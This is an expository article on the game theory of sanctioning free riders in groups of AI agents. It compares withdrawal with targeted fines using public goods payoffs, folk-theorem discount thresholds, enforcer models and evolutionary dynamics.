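# Punishing Defectors While Continuing to Cooperate in Groups of AI Agents

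## Why stopping cooperation is a poor punishment in a group

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Groups of AI agents can face one as easily as groups of people. For example, several software agents, each working for a different owner, might maintain a shared store of checked facts. Every agent uses the store, but checking takes computing time. Each agent therefore does best by reading what the others have checked and checking nothing itself, but if they all do this, there is no store. An agent that takes the shared benefit without contributing is called a defector, or free rider.

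When one agent defects, the others can stop contributing too (withdrawal), or they can keep contributing and do something that lowers only the defector's payoff (a targeted sanction). Economists and biologists have compared the two responses for decades, mostly in people and animals, and designers of multi-agent AI systems face the same choice.

### From two players to many

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so a self-interested player defects in a single round. When the game is repeated, a player's move can affect how the partner treats it in later rounds. The classic strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A player who defects against it gains in that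 round but loses out in the next. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, credit this research with showing that self-interested pairs can cooperate if they meet repeatedly and later rounds count for enough. They also mention the biologist Richard Alexander's proposal that such reciprocity holds whole societies together, but add that most formal models make it doubtful.

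To see where the trouble starts, it helps to have a game for larger groups. In the public goods game each player receives some tokens and decides how many to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all players, whoever paid. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of player i in one round as

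πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na.

Here y is the number of tokens each player starts with, gᵢ is the number player i contributes, n is the number of players, and a is the marginal per-capita return, the amount each player gets back from one token in the pool. Because a is below 1, a player who contributes a token gets back less than a token and would do better to keep it, even though the group as a whole gets back more than a token because na is above 1. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Social norms and human cooperation*, point out that the prisoner's dilemma is the special case with two players and an all-or-nothing choice.

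Fehr and Gächter gave groups of four players 20 tokens each and set *a* at 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one keeps its tokens while the others contribute theirs, it earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the other three earn 24 each. The defector gains 12 tokens and each of the others loses 8. The volunteers in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* played for the same amounts.

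### Withdrawal and a fine compared

Now let the cooperators respond. The payoffs for one round, in tokens, are these:

| What the players do | Defector | Each remaining contributor | Each withdrawer | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | – | 32 | – | 128 |
| One defects | 44 | 24 | – | 116 |
| One cooperator then withdraws | 36 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Two withdraw | 28 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
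| All three withdraw | 20 | – | 20 | 80 |
| Nobody withdraws; cooperators spend 5 on a fine | 29 | 24, less its share of the 5 | – | 96 |

When one cooperator withdraws, the defector loses 8 tokens, but so does each of the two players who did nothing wrong. The withdrawer gains 12, and the group as a whole loses 12. Withdrawing can't hurt only the defector, because each token missing from the pool reduces every player's payoff by 0.4. The defector still earns 36, more than the 32 it would have earned by cooperating. Defection becomes worse than cooperation only if a second cooperator withdraws, which leaves the one remaining contributor with 8.

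In a pair with the same multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed returns 0.8 to both players. Mutual cooperation again pays 32, and a lone defector gets 36. If the partner stops contributing, the defector's payoff drops by 16 tokens to 20. Withdrawal punishes only the defector because there is no third player to hurt. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that this is why reciprocity solves the problem of cooperation in pairs but breaks down in larger groups, where nobody can retaliate against one defector without damaging everyone's cooperation.

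In the last row of the table, the cooperators keep their contributions unchanged, so the pool still holds 60. Together they spend 5 tokens on a fine, and each token takes 3 from the defector. The defector loses 15, more than the 12 it gained, and ends at 29.

A fine destroys 20 tokens in the round it is imposed, 5 spent on imposing it and 15 taken from the defector, while the group loses only 12 when one cooperator withdraws. But deterring the defector takes two withdrawals, which lose the group 24, and the one player who kept contributing loses 16, as much as the defector does. The larger difference comes in later rounds. If the fined defector starts to contribute, the group's total returns to 128 in the next round. After two withdrawals, three players have to start contributing again, and each has reason to wait for the others.

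The effect of punishment depends on how much the defector loses for each token the cooperators spend. At a rate of 1 to 1, the same 5 tokens would leave the defector with 39, well above 32, and the cooperators would have to spend more than 12 to make defection a loss. Roberts notes that experimenters widely use the 1-to-3 rate without justifying it. In the experiments that Fehr and Fischbacher review, each unit spent on punishment usually took between 2 and 4 from the target. Outside a laboratory, nobody guarantees such a rate, although the designer of a platform for AI agents could set one.

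In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) compare punishing defectors with withdrawing cooperation. They argue against withdrawal because it ends the exploitation only by giving up the benefits of cooperation. Fehr and Gächter describe how withdrawal can make cooperation collapse across a whole group. Players who would punish a free rider but have no means to do so can respond only by defecting themselves. A few selfish members can therefore lead the others to defect, even when most of the group would rather cooperate.

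### Withdrawal looks like defection

A second problem with withdrawal is that an observer cannot tell it from defection. In the third row of the table, two players contributed nothing and earned 36 each, one out of greed and the other in protest, and the contributions alone do not show which is which. A third player that answers defection by withdrawing now sees two apparent defectors instead of one, so it has more reason to withdraw.

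*Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2016) describes a game in which three players can each contribute between 0 and 10. Two are reciprocators, who return what they get. In the first round they each contribute 10 and the third player contributes nothing. In the next round, a reciprocator could give 10 to match its fellow cooperator, 0 to match the free rider, or 5 as the average of the two. If one reciprocator gives 5 and the other gives 0, the one that gave 5 loses from a cut meant for the free rider, and has less reason to contribute in the round after. In a pair, the defector only has to understand why its partner cut back, but in a group the reciprocators must also understand one another. Ozono and colleagues argue that this gets harder with every added player.

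Their own experiment suggests that withdrawal works better when nobody has to guess. In it, 168 students played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In some groups, a rule capped how much each member could contribute. The cap started at 10 points, rose by 10 after each round in which everyone reached it, and dropped to the lowest member's contribution whenever someone fell short. This made withdrawal automatic and equal for all. From the tenth round on, these groups contributed more than groups playing the ordinary game. Their total profit averaged 2,643 points, compared with 2,274 in the ordinary game. When the cap was only a target that members were free to exceed, the average was 2,280.

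The case against withdrawal is strongest when agents decide independently when and how far to cut back. A designer who controls the rules can remove the confusion, but withdrawal still can't be aimed only at the defector. One member that never contributes, whether from greed or a bug, would keep everyone else's contributions near the minimum for the rest of the game.

### Sanctions among AI agents, and exclusion

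For AI agents, a sanction could be a fine in the credits they trade with, a lower rating that other agents can see, or the loss of an allocation such as computing time. To count as a sanction, the act must lower the payoff of one chosen agent and leave the sanctioner's own contribution unchanged. The same measure may therefore be a sanction for one agent but not for another, since an agent that gives no weight to its rating loses nothing when the rating falls.

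A cooperating punisher always contributes and also sanctions defectors. In the 2022 model in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, punishers of this kind fine each defector, while excluders, a separate type, shut defectors out. Unlike a sanction, exclusion ends cooperation with the target. The threat of it can work, and Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model in which the threat of ostracism keeps purely selfish players cooperating in every round but the last. But exclusion requires a good that the group can withhold, and by the usual definition nobody can keep a member from using a public good. Exclusion also gives up the chance that the member will contribute again. Suppose three cooperators each contribute 20 tokens, and each token in the pool returns 0.4 to every player. They earn 24 each from the pool whether they expel the defector or not. If a fine got the defector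 to contribute 20 as well, they would earn 32 each. In practice a sanction can amount to exclusion, as when an agent's rating falls so low that no other agent will deal with it.

### Who pays, who gets hit, and who hits back

A targeted sanction has three problems that are absent or milder when agents withdraw cooperation instead: someone must use resources to impose it, it may hit the wrong agent, and the target may retaliate.

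Fining a defector costs the sender tokens, whereas withdrawing saved the withdrawer 12 in the example. If one cooperator pays all 5 tokens of the fine, it ends the round with 19 while the other two keep 24, and all three benefit equally if the defector reforms. The other two are second-order free riders, agents that cooperate but leave the cost of punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers supply a public good, which cooperators who do not punish can exploit. Krasnow and colleagues describe the standard worry that non-punishers do better and gradually displace the punishers, leaving nothing to deter defectors. Roberts is less pessimistic. In the example, a reformed defector is worth 8 tokens a round to each cooperator, so a lone punisher that spent 5 is ahead after one round of renewed cooperation, though it would be further ahead if another agent had paid.

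One response is to change who punishes. In peer punishment, each member decides for itself whether to punish, while institutional punishment leaves the decision to a leader, a vote or a fixed rule. *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2011) notes that most theoretical work had assumed peer punishment. An institution can spread the burden of punishing over all members, but someone then has to make unwilling members contribute. In third-party punishment, the punisher is an agent that took no part in the interaction. Fehr and Fischbacher describe people who paid to punish defectors in a game between two strangers, though they had nothing to gain by it.

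Punishing the right agent takes more information than withdrawing cooperation. A player can withdraw as soon as it sees that the pool is smaller than it should be, but to fine a defector it must know which player held back, and preferably by how much. Fehr and Gächter showed players every individual contribution after each round when punishment was possible, and only the total when it was not. The amount matters because a small lapse does not call for a large fine. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) build learning agents that scale the sanction to the severity of the defection, partly to avoid spending on punishment that has no effect.

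Even with good information, punishment may not fall on defectors, because some punishers target cooperators on purpose. This is called antisocial punishment, though Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, use the term more narrowly, for punishing the members who contribute most. The 2019 review *Punishment* finds that most punishment in experiments falls on defectors, but that in some societies cooperators are about as likely to be punished. According to Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, antisocial punishment by free riders reduces cooperation. A player that contributes along with everyone else and is then fined 15 tokens ends with 17, less than the 20 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Institutions can also punish the wrong agents. In the simulations of *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional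 interventions* (2026), an institution that punished defectors raised cooperation, but one that punished the punishers drove it almost to zero, lower than with no institution.

The remaining danger is retaliation. Suppose the fined defector, which has 29 tokens, spends 5 to punish the lone punisher. The defector falls to 24 tokens and the punisher falls from 19 to 4. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, a 2022 experiment with pairs, gives some evidence of this danger, since players whose partners had punished them were more likely to punish in return and gave back less than before. Roberts suggests that retaliation between equally strong sides would change the real rate of punishment from 1:3 to about 1:1. By his calculation, punishing can still be worthwhile at that rate, provided the defector eventually gives in and cooperates. Fehr and Gächter's players had little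 chance to take revenge on a particular punisher because they learned only the total punishment they had received, not who had sent it. Agents that sanction one another under their own names, on a platform that keeps a log, would not have that protection.

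## Repeated-game theory on when the threat to sanction is credible

A fine deters a defector only if the defector expects the others to impose it. Imposing it lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each cooperator would rather leave it to someone else, and the threat may be a bluff. In game theory, whether agents that care only about their own payoffs would carry out the threat depends on what happens next to an agent that refuses to punish.

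### Threats that agents would carry out

A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This definition allows empty threats. Suppose each player threatens to spend everything it has on ruining any defector. Nobody defects, so nobody has to carry out the threat, and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium even though no player would ruin itself to punish a defector. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires that no player can gain by changing its strategy at any point the game could reach, including just after a defection.

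The central result about these equilibria is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves it for players that value later payoffs less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also represent the probability that there will be a next round, in which case the game lasts two rounds on average when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9.

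The theorem also uses each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. In the public goods game without fines, this is 20, since a player can always keep its tokens. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give every player more than its minimax payoff can be achieved in some subgame-perfect equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem needs one further condition.

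Full cooperation is only one of the outcomes that the folk theorem shows patient agents could sustain. It gives each of the four players an average payoff of 32. In another, one player never contributes and averages 44, while the other three always contribute and average 24 each. A discount factor of 0.75 is enough to keep those three contributing if a lapse by any of them would end all contributions for good.

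The hard part of the proof is giving punishers a reason to punish. One approach is to threaten to punish anyone who refuses, then anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on without end. Earlier proofs did this for players who don't discount future payoffs, but Fudenberg and Maskin show how it can fail when players do. In their example, a punisher loses 2 in each round of punishing, while its target is held to a payoff of 0. To make the punisher accept that loss, the others must threaten it with a longer punishment, which requires a still longer one to back it up. But rounds in the far future count for little, so beyond some length, extending a punishment barely makes it worse.

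For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward the punishers:

1. Everyone plays the agreed actions until some player deviates.
2. The others hold the deviator to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to wipe out its gain.
3. After that, everyone moves to a new arrangement for good, in which each punisher averages slightly more than it would have if it had been the one punished. Fudenberg and Maskin call this bonus ε.

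A player that deviates during the second or third step becomes the new target and forfeits its bonus. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff for a limited number of rounds, whereas the bonus lasts forever, so a sufficiently patient player prefers to punish. The theorem also requires that the group be able to reward its members separately. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which all players always receive the same payoff. The theorem fails in that game because nobody can hurt or reward one player without doing the same to the rest.

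### How patient the four players must be

Their proof shows that some discount factor below 1 is high enough. For the four-player game one can work out how high.

Take permanent withdrawal first, with no fines available. Everyone contributes 20 tokens until someone defects, and from then on nobody contributes. A defector gains 12 in the current round, as before, and loses 12 in each later one, when it gets 20 instead of 32. The later losses add up to 12δ/(1 − δ), so contributing is at least as good as defecting if

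12 ≤ 12δ/(1 − δ), that is, δ ≥ 0.5.

Permanent withdrawal is the harshest the group can threaten, because the others cannot push a player's payoff below 20 per round. A shorter withdrawal deters defection only if players are more patient. If the group stops contributing for two rounds and then resumes, the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.62. If it stops for only one round, no discount factor below 1 is enough. Fudenberg and Maskin give a two-player prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 0.5 as permanent withdrawal, below which both players defect in every round.

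Adding a second stage to each round lets players fine one another, at the earlier rate of 1 to 3, after seeing who contributed. Fines totaling 12 tokens cancel the defector's gain, and any higher total makes defection a loss. If the three contributors split the 12 equally, each spends 4/3 of a token to take 4 from the defector. Because the fine comes in the same round as the defection, it works even on a defector that gives no weight to the future.

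The punishers now need the patience instead, though much less of it. Suppose that if any of them fails to pay, all contributions and fines stop for good. A player that keeps its 4/3 then loses 12 in every later round, so it pays if

4/3 ≤ 12δ/(1 − δ), that is, δ ≥ 0.1.

The threat of collapse still deters deviation, but it has to outweigh a loss of 4/3 rather than a temptation of 12.

The group can also enforce sanctions without threatening to end cooperation. Suppose everyone always contributes, and any player who fails to pay its share of the cost of a fine is itself fined 12 by the other three in the next round. A player will then pay its share if 4/3 ≤ 12δ, or δ ≥ 1/9. This response is central to the question of stable cooperation because the cooperators never withdraw and every penalty hits one chosen agent. After a single defection, it requires only slightly more patience than the threat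 of collapse, but it requires more information, since players must see who paid for the fines as well as who contributed.

### Several offenders at once

Both low thresholds assume a single defector, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium has to hold after every possible history, including those in which several players defect at once. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that everyone ignores such joint defections. This is valid because an equilibrium only has to withstand one player changing its strategy at a time, but it means that agents that defect together go unpunished. Software agents could do so without conspiring, since several that run on the same model could make the same mistake in the same round.

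The loophole closes if every player, including those that defected, pays 4/3 tokens towards the fine of each other player that defected. A player facing three defectors then owes 4 tokens. If cooperation collapses when a player fails to pay, paying is worthwhile only if 4 ≤ 12δ/(1 − δ), so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.25. If only contributors paid for the fines, a lone contributor would have to spend 12 tokens to fine three defectors, after a round in which it earned 8. Even with savings to draw on, it would do so only if δ were at least 0.5, the same threshold as for permanent withdrawal.

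If failing to punish leads to a fine instead of the collapse of cooperation, fines for separate offenses must add up. A player that failed to punish last round expects a fine of 12 this round. If 12 were the maximum, it could also defect this round and keep the 12 it gained. The others must therefore fine it 24 if it defects, which costs each of them 8/3. They will do that only if 8/3 ≤ 12δ, where δ is the discount factor and 12δ is the discounted fine for refusing, so δ must be at least 2/9. In the worst history, all three other players failed to punish last round and defected in this one. The fourth must then spend 8 tokens on fining them, and 8 ≤ 12δ requires δ to be at least 2/3.

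The lowest discount factors at which each arrangement holds, assuming that players can pay out of savings, are as follows:

| What backs the rule | After one defection | If players lapse one at a time | After every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent withdrawal, no fines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fines, with collapse if anyone fails to pay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Fines only, with non-payers fined next round | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |

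Fines without withdrawal therefore require little patience when lapses are rare and isolated, but more patience than permanent withdrawal when all the failures happen at once. Making the fine proportional to what a player left unpaid would lower the last figure back to 1/9. But if all four players refused to pay, each would owe three times as much in the next round, and soon more than any of them could earn. Fudenberg and Maskin describe this danger in general terms: punishments may have to become more severe as refusals continue.

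Agents that deal with one another often can easily meet these thresholds. A group with a 90% chance of another round meets all of them. The thresholds matter more on an open platform, where an agent can take its gain and leave, or return under a new name.

### When the last round is known

The calculations assume that no round is known to be the last. If all four players know the game ends after round 100, a player that saves its 4/3 in the final fining stage faces no later punishment, so nobody pays for fines. Without fines, nobody contributes in round 100 either. The players can foresee this in round 99, so refusing to punish again has no consequence, because nobody will contribute in round 100 whatever they do. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never starts. The threat of permanent withdrawal fails in the same way.

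This argument need not apply to expulsion if expelling someone doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff. In the ostracism model mentioned earlier, from *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989), such expulsion keeps selfish players cooperating until the last round. Each round opens with a vote in which a single "blackball" from any member excludes another for that round. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. Under a strategy called Banishment, players cooperate until the last round and blackball anyone who has broken the rules, including anyone who failed to blackball a rule-breaker.

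Everyone will defect in the last round, so the others lose nothing by expelling a member before it. They can therefore credibly threaten to expel anyone who defects in the next-to-last round, and that threat supports the threats in earlier rounds. Expulsion must also leave the defector sufficiently worse off. To deter a defection in the next-to-last round of the four-player game, an expelled member would have to earn at most 8 tokens in the last round, 12 fewer than each remaining member gets when nobody contributes.

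The argument depends on blackballing being free. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen acknowledge that if punishment had a direct cost, such as the tax that pays for a prison, members would not punish in the last round and the whole argument would fail. The kind of fine used here has such a cost.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also propose a remedy they call "a little morality", in which each player gets a small satisfaction from punishing someone who broke the rules. In the four-player game, an agent that valued its part in punishing a defector at slightly more than 4/3 of a token would pay its share even in round 100, the last, so the threat would hold in every round. This morality is different from kindness, and they note that altruists might undermine the threat by refusing to hurt wrongdoers. Whether or not people have such a preference, a designer can try to build it into an agent, or can make the end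 of the game unpredictable instead.

Doubt about the other players' motives can have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Maskin study long games with a fixed end in which each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning it follows a set rule of cooperation and punishment even when this lowers its own payoff. Sane players then have a reason to act as if they too might be crazy, and cooperation can last through most of the game.

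### Leaving punishment to specialists

In the models so far, every agent both contributes and punishes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, separate the two jobs and ask which arrangement supports the most cooperation. Their basic model has k producers and one enforcer. In each round, each producer chooses a level of cooperation x, which lowers its own payoff by x and raises every other member's payoff, including the enforcer's, by f(x). The enforcer then chooses how severely to punish each producer. Punishing a producer at level y lowers the enforcer's payoff by y and the producer's by g(y). Both f and g increase at a diminishing rate.

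In what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a one-time enforcer punishment equilibrium, the enforcer punishes a deviating producer once, in the same round, and everyone returns to normal in the next. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop cooperating for good. The highest levels of cooperation and punishment that this can sustain satisfy

x = g(y) and y = (δ/(1 − δ)) · k · f(x).

What the producer gains by not cooperating must equal the harm from the punishment, and what the enforcer loses by punishing must equal the value of all the cooperation it would lose by not punishing. The equation for y has the same form as the condition that gave 0.1 above, where a player weighed 4/3 of a token now against 12 tokens in every later round.

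Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that withdrawing cooperation in addition to punishing a defector can weaken deterrence. Suppose each token the enforcer spends on punishment takes 3 tokens from the defector. If the producers respond to a defection by withholding cooperation worth 1 token to each member, the defector loses 1 token. But the enforcer also loses 1, so it is willing to spend 1 token less on punishment, which reduces the punishment by 3. The defector ends up 2 tokens better off than if the producers had kept cooperating.

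Withdrawal therefore backfires whenever an extra unit of the enforcer's effort reduces the deviator's payoff by more than one unit. If that holds at every level of punishment, only the enforcer punishes deviators in the best equilibrium. When punishment is less effective, the best equilibrium adds a round of "repentance", in which the deviator cooperates in full while the other producers cut back. If the group can exclude a single member from the benefits of cooperation, ostracism replaces repentance. If punishment has almost no effect, withdrawing cooperation alone works nearly as well as any other response.

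Punishing a deviator once also works better than spreading the punishment over several rounds. When punishment is spread out, a deviator that still has some to come is less willing to return to full cooperation, and a producer that never cooperated would face less punishment in total.

A member that enforces does not produce, so a group with an enforcer loses that member's output. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the group is better off without an enforcer if the first unit of punishing effort lowers a deviator's payoff by no more than (1 − δ)/(1 + δk), where δ is the discount factor. For a group of four that might turn one member into an enforcer, k is 3, so the limit is 0.2 when δ is 0.5. The case for having an enforcer is stronger when members are more patient, the group is larger or punishment is more effective. This result assumes that the group is cooperating less than would be ideal,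 which is the usual problem.

The enforcer still has a reason to do its duty, because the others may stop cooperating if it doesn't, and it would lose the benefits of their cooperation. It produces nothing that they could punish it for withholding, and in the basic model nobody can fine it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider enforcers that can punish one another. When one fails in its duty, the others punish it, but producers also stop cooperating for a round. In a hierarchy, each enforcer fears punishment from the level above, and those at the top fear the collapse of cooperation. The same threat can deter an enforcer from robbing the producers, provided they can see robbery as easily as a failure to punish.

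The other agents' threat to stop contributing therefore works on a policing agent only if the platform ties its pay to what they produce. The enforcer in the model shares in the output, directly or through a tax, so it loses when the others stop contributing. An agent paid a flat fee whether or not the others contributed would lose nothing if they stopped.

Accidents are also less dangerous when cooperation collapses only after a failure to punish, rather than after any defection. Suppose each of the four players in the earlier example has a 1% chance in each round of failing to contribute by mistake. Under permanent withdrawal, one mistake ends cooperation, so the chance of collapse is about 4% per round. If collapse requires a defection and then a failure to punish, and each of the three punishers also fails 1% of the time, the chance is about 0.12% per round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky make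 the same comparison in general form. When players err with a small probability ε, the probability of collapse is of order ε under pure withdrawal and of order ε² under enforcer punishment. Their clearest results assume that all players see everything that happens, and they prove only partial versions for players that see less.

### When outsiders should join in

Some agents deal with one another in pairs instead of through a common pool. Bendor and Mookherjee (1990), in *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation*, examine whether agents that were not cheated should also punish the cheater in this setting. A simple calculation shows why punishment by these outsiders may add nothing.

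Suppose an agent trades with three others. Cheating a partner gains it 12 once but loses it 12 in every later round, because that partner stops cooperating. The agent stays honest if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Now suppose all three partners stop cooperating with anyone who cheats one of them. An agent that decides to cheat will then cheat all three at once, gaining 36 once and losing 36 in every later round, so the threshold is still 0.5. *Communitarian versus Universalistic Norms* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 2008) calls third-party sanctions "superfluous" in this kind of setting, a community based on its members' similarity.

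The result changes when relationships are lopsided. Suppose three agents form a ring, and each gets 6 per round from dealing with one neighbour, 18 from dealing with the other, and a one-time gain of 12 from cheating either. If only the cheated neighbour punishes, the weaker relationship survives only if δ is at least 2/3. If both neighbours punish, an agent that cheats them both gains 24 once and then loses 24 per round, so a δ of 0.5 is enough. At that δ, the threat of losing 18 per round is more than enough to deter cheating in the stronger relationship, and joint punishment uses the surplus to deter cheating in the weaker one.

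Maggi reaches a similar conclusion about trade between nations. The World Trade Organization cannot enforce agreements directly, but it can verify violations and tell third parties about them. In Maggi's model, this matters most when trading relationships between pairs of countries are strongly imbalanced. Agents that differ greatly in what they supply and need would be in the same position, and a third party could punish a cheater only if it learned who had cheated.

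*Norms in Law and Economics* points out that third-party enforcement can in theory exist purely as a convention, even if outsiders feel no disapproval. An outsider would then punish because others would treat its failure to punish as an offence, which is also what made each of the four players accept its loss of 4/3.

### Threats that enforce harmful or pointless rules

A serious objection to that mechanism is that it can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. Suppose a group adopts a rule that each agent must destroy 10 tokens every round. Anyone who disobeys saves 10 tokens but is fined 12, and anyone who fails to pay 4/3 towards a fine is fined 12 in the next round. After a single act of disobedience, the rule holds at a discount factor of 1/9, just as the rule to contribute did. All the agents would be better off without the rule, but none gains by breaking it alone.

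Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example in which the threat of expulsion can sustain a custom that leaves everyone worse off. Six players choose in each of two rounds between the custom, which gives them 25 each if all follow it, and an alternative, which gives them 100 each if all choose it. Without expulsion, they choose the alternative in both rounds and earn 200 each. With expulsion, there is a second equilibrium in which they follow the custom in the first round and earn 125 each in total. A player that departs from the custom alone gets 40 in the first round, but the others expel it and it loses 150 in the second. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention duelling and the refusal to hire Black workers as customs that might survive this way.

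Other work extends the objection that punishment can sustain behavior other than cooperation to players that do not calculate their best strategy. Boyd and Richerson (1992) include the objection in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, combines genetic and cultural transmission and finds that norms can be stable even when they lower the payoffs of both the individual and the group.

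Withdrawal is less open to this abuse. The threat that everyone will stop following a rule can't enforce a rule to destroy tokens, because players would be better off if everyone stopped. In the public goods game, withdrawal can never support an outcome that leaves a player with less than the 20 tokens it can secure alone. Fines can, so the option to fine makes it possible both to sustain cooperation among less patient agents and to hold them in arrangements worse than no cooperation at all. An enforcer that acts only for fear of losing the benefits of cooperation gives some protection, since it has no reason to defend a rule that benefits nobody.

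A group may not settle on a good equilibrium even if its members can talk to each other. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen report that many theorists would expect such players to choose the efficient outcome, because it is simpler and better and so stands out, but the two are not convinced, because historical accident may already have established a different equilibrium. Talk alone may also fail to change an inherited bad custom if proposing a change counts as an offence.

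In their model, a "little morality", meaning a small taste for punishing defectors, makes cooperation the unique equilibrium of the game with a fixed number of rounds. But this result depends on what the players enjoy punishing, since a taste for punishing anyone who departs from custom would secure the six players' bad custom just as firmly. Fudenberg and Maskin show that when players suspect one another of irrationality, a long finite game can produce any outcome that the folk theorem allows, depending on the form of irrationality they suspect.

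Acemoglu and Wolitzky look for the equilibrium with the most cooperation and compare what it takes to sustain it, which avoids the question of which equilibrium agents will reach. This approach is reasonable for someone who writes a platform's rules and can announce them to every agent before the first round. The announcement tells agents which equilibrium to expect, but fines will enforce a badly written rule as reliably as a good one. Where nobody can announce anything, the outcome depends on how agents come to adopt their strategies, which the folk theorem doesn't cover.

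## Evolutionary models of cooperators who punish

The folk theorem assumes that agents work out which strategy serves them best. Agents in evolutionary models don't need to do this. Each follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common, because agents copy whoever is doing well or because successful agents have more offspring. Researchers can use these models to study whether a strategy of contributing and punishing would spread in a population that starts without it, and whether it would last once it was common.

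### How strategies spread

The standard description is the replicator equation, which García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, write as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below.

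The equation leaves out luck, which matters in a finite population. In the usual finite models, one agent at a time copies another, with a preference for high earners, and there is a small chance of switching to a random strategy, which modelers call mutation. When two strategies earn the same, their shares drift, changing at random until one strategy disappears. In a population of 100, a new strategy that starts with a single agent and earns the same as the existing one has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone this way.

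Agents from a large population meet in random groups of four and play the public goods game with 20 tokens each. Some are defectors, some are cooperating punishers, and some are plain contributors, who never punish and are therefore second-order free riders. Each punisher spends 5 tokens to fine each defector in its group 15 tokens. If k members contribute, d defect and w of the contributors punish, a plain contributor earns 8k, a punisher earns 8k − 5d, and a defector earns 20 + 8k − 15w.

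| Group of four | Defector | Plain contributor | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four defectors | 20 | – | – |
| Three defectors, one punisher | 13 | – | −7 |
| One defector, three punishers | −1 | – | 19 |
| One defector, one contributor, two punishers | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| One defector, two contributors, one punisher | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| No defectors | – | 32 | 32 |

A rare punisher fines so many defectors that it ends the round with −7, while defectors in other groups earn 20. If punishers make up a share p of the population and everyone else defects, punishers average 39p − 7 and defectors average 20 − 21p. Punishers therefore spread only if they already make up more than 45% of the population.

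Above that share, punishers drive defectors out. Plain contributors then earn the same 32 as punishers, so their share can grow by chance. Whenever a stray defector appears, contributors earn 5 more than punishers do. The punishers' share can shrink for a long time without any visible effect. But a lone defector among contributors and punishers earns 44 − 45p on average, which exceeds 32 once the punishers' share, p, falls below about 27%. Defectors then return, and punishers are too rare to stop them.

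### Keeping plain contributors from taking over

One of the oldest proposals is to punish those who fail to punish. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) simulated 20 agents with two traits. Boldness set how readily an agent defected, and vengefulness set how often it punished a defection it saw. Punishing lowered the punisher's own score, so vengefulness tended to decline, and agents then gained by defecting. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punished anyone who saw a defection and let it pass. The norm against defection became established in all five runs with the metanorm. The model gave each agent a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment, so no agent could punish defectors often but rarely punish those who let defections pass. Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and found that running it for longer or changing its settings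 slightly could reverse the result.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that fining non-punishers made surprisingly little difference in their model. Agents can be seen failing to punish only when there is a defector to punish. In a population of punishers and plain contributors nobody defects, so nobody can tell the two apart, and plain contributors still spread by drift, as they do without the fines.

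Under pool punishment, agents pay into a punishment fund before they know whether anyone will defect. This exposes those who don't pay for punishment, even when everyone contributes to the public good. Sigmund and colleagues compared pool punishment with peer punishment in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010). Peer punishers did better if only defectors faced fines, and pool punishers did better if those who had not paid into the fund faced fines too.

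Suppose each pool punisher in the four-player game pays 5 tokens every round. When all four players contribute, those who paid earn 27 and a plain contributor earns 32. This constant advantage lets plain contributors take over faster than they would by drift. If the fund also fines nonpayers 15, plain contributors earn 17 and disappear. The group spends 20 tokens a round to maintain this stability, even when nobody has defected for years.

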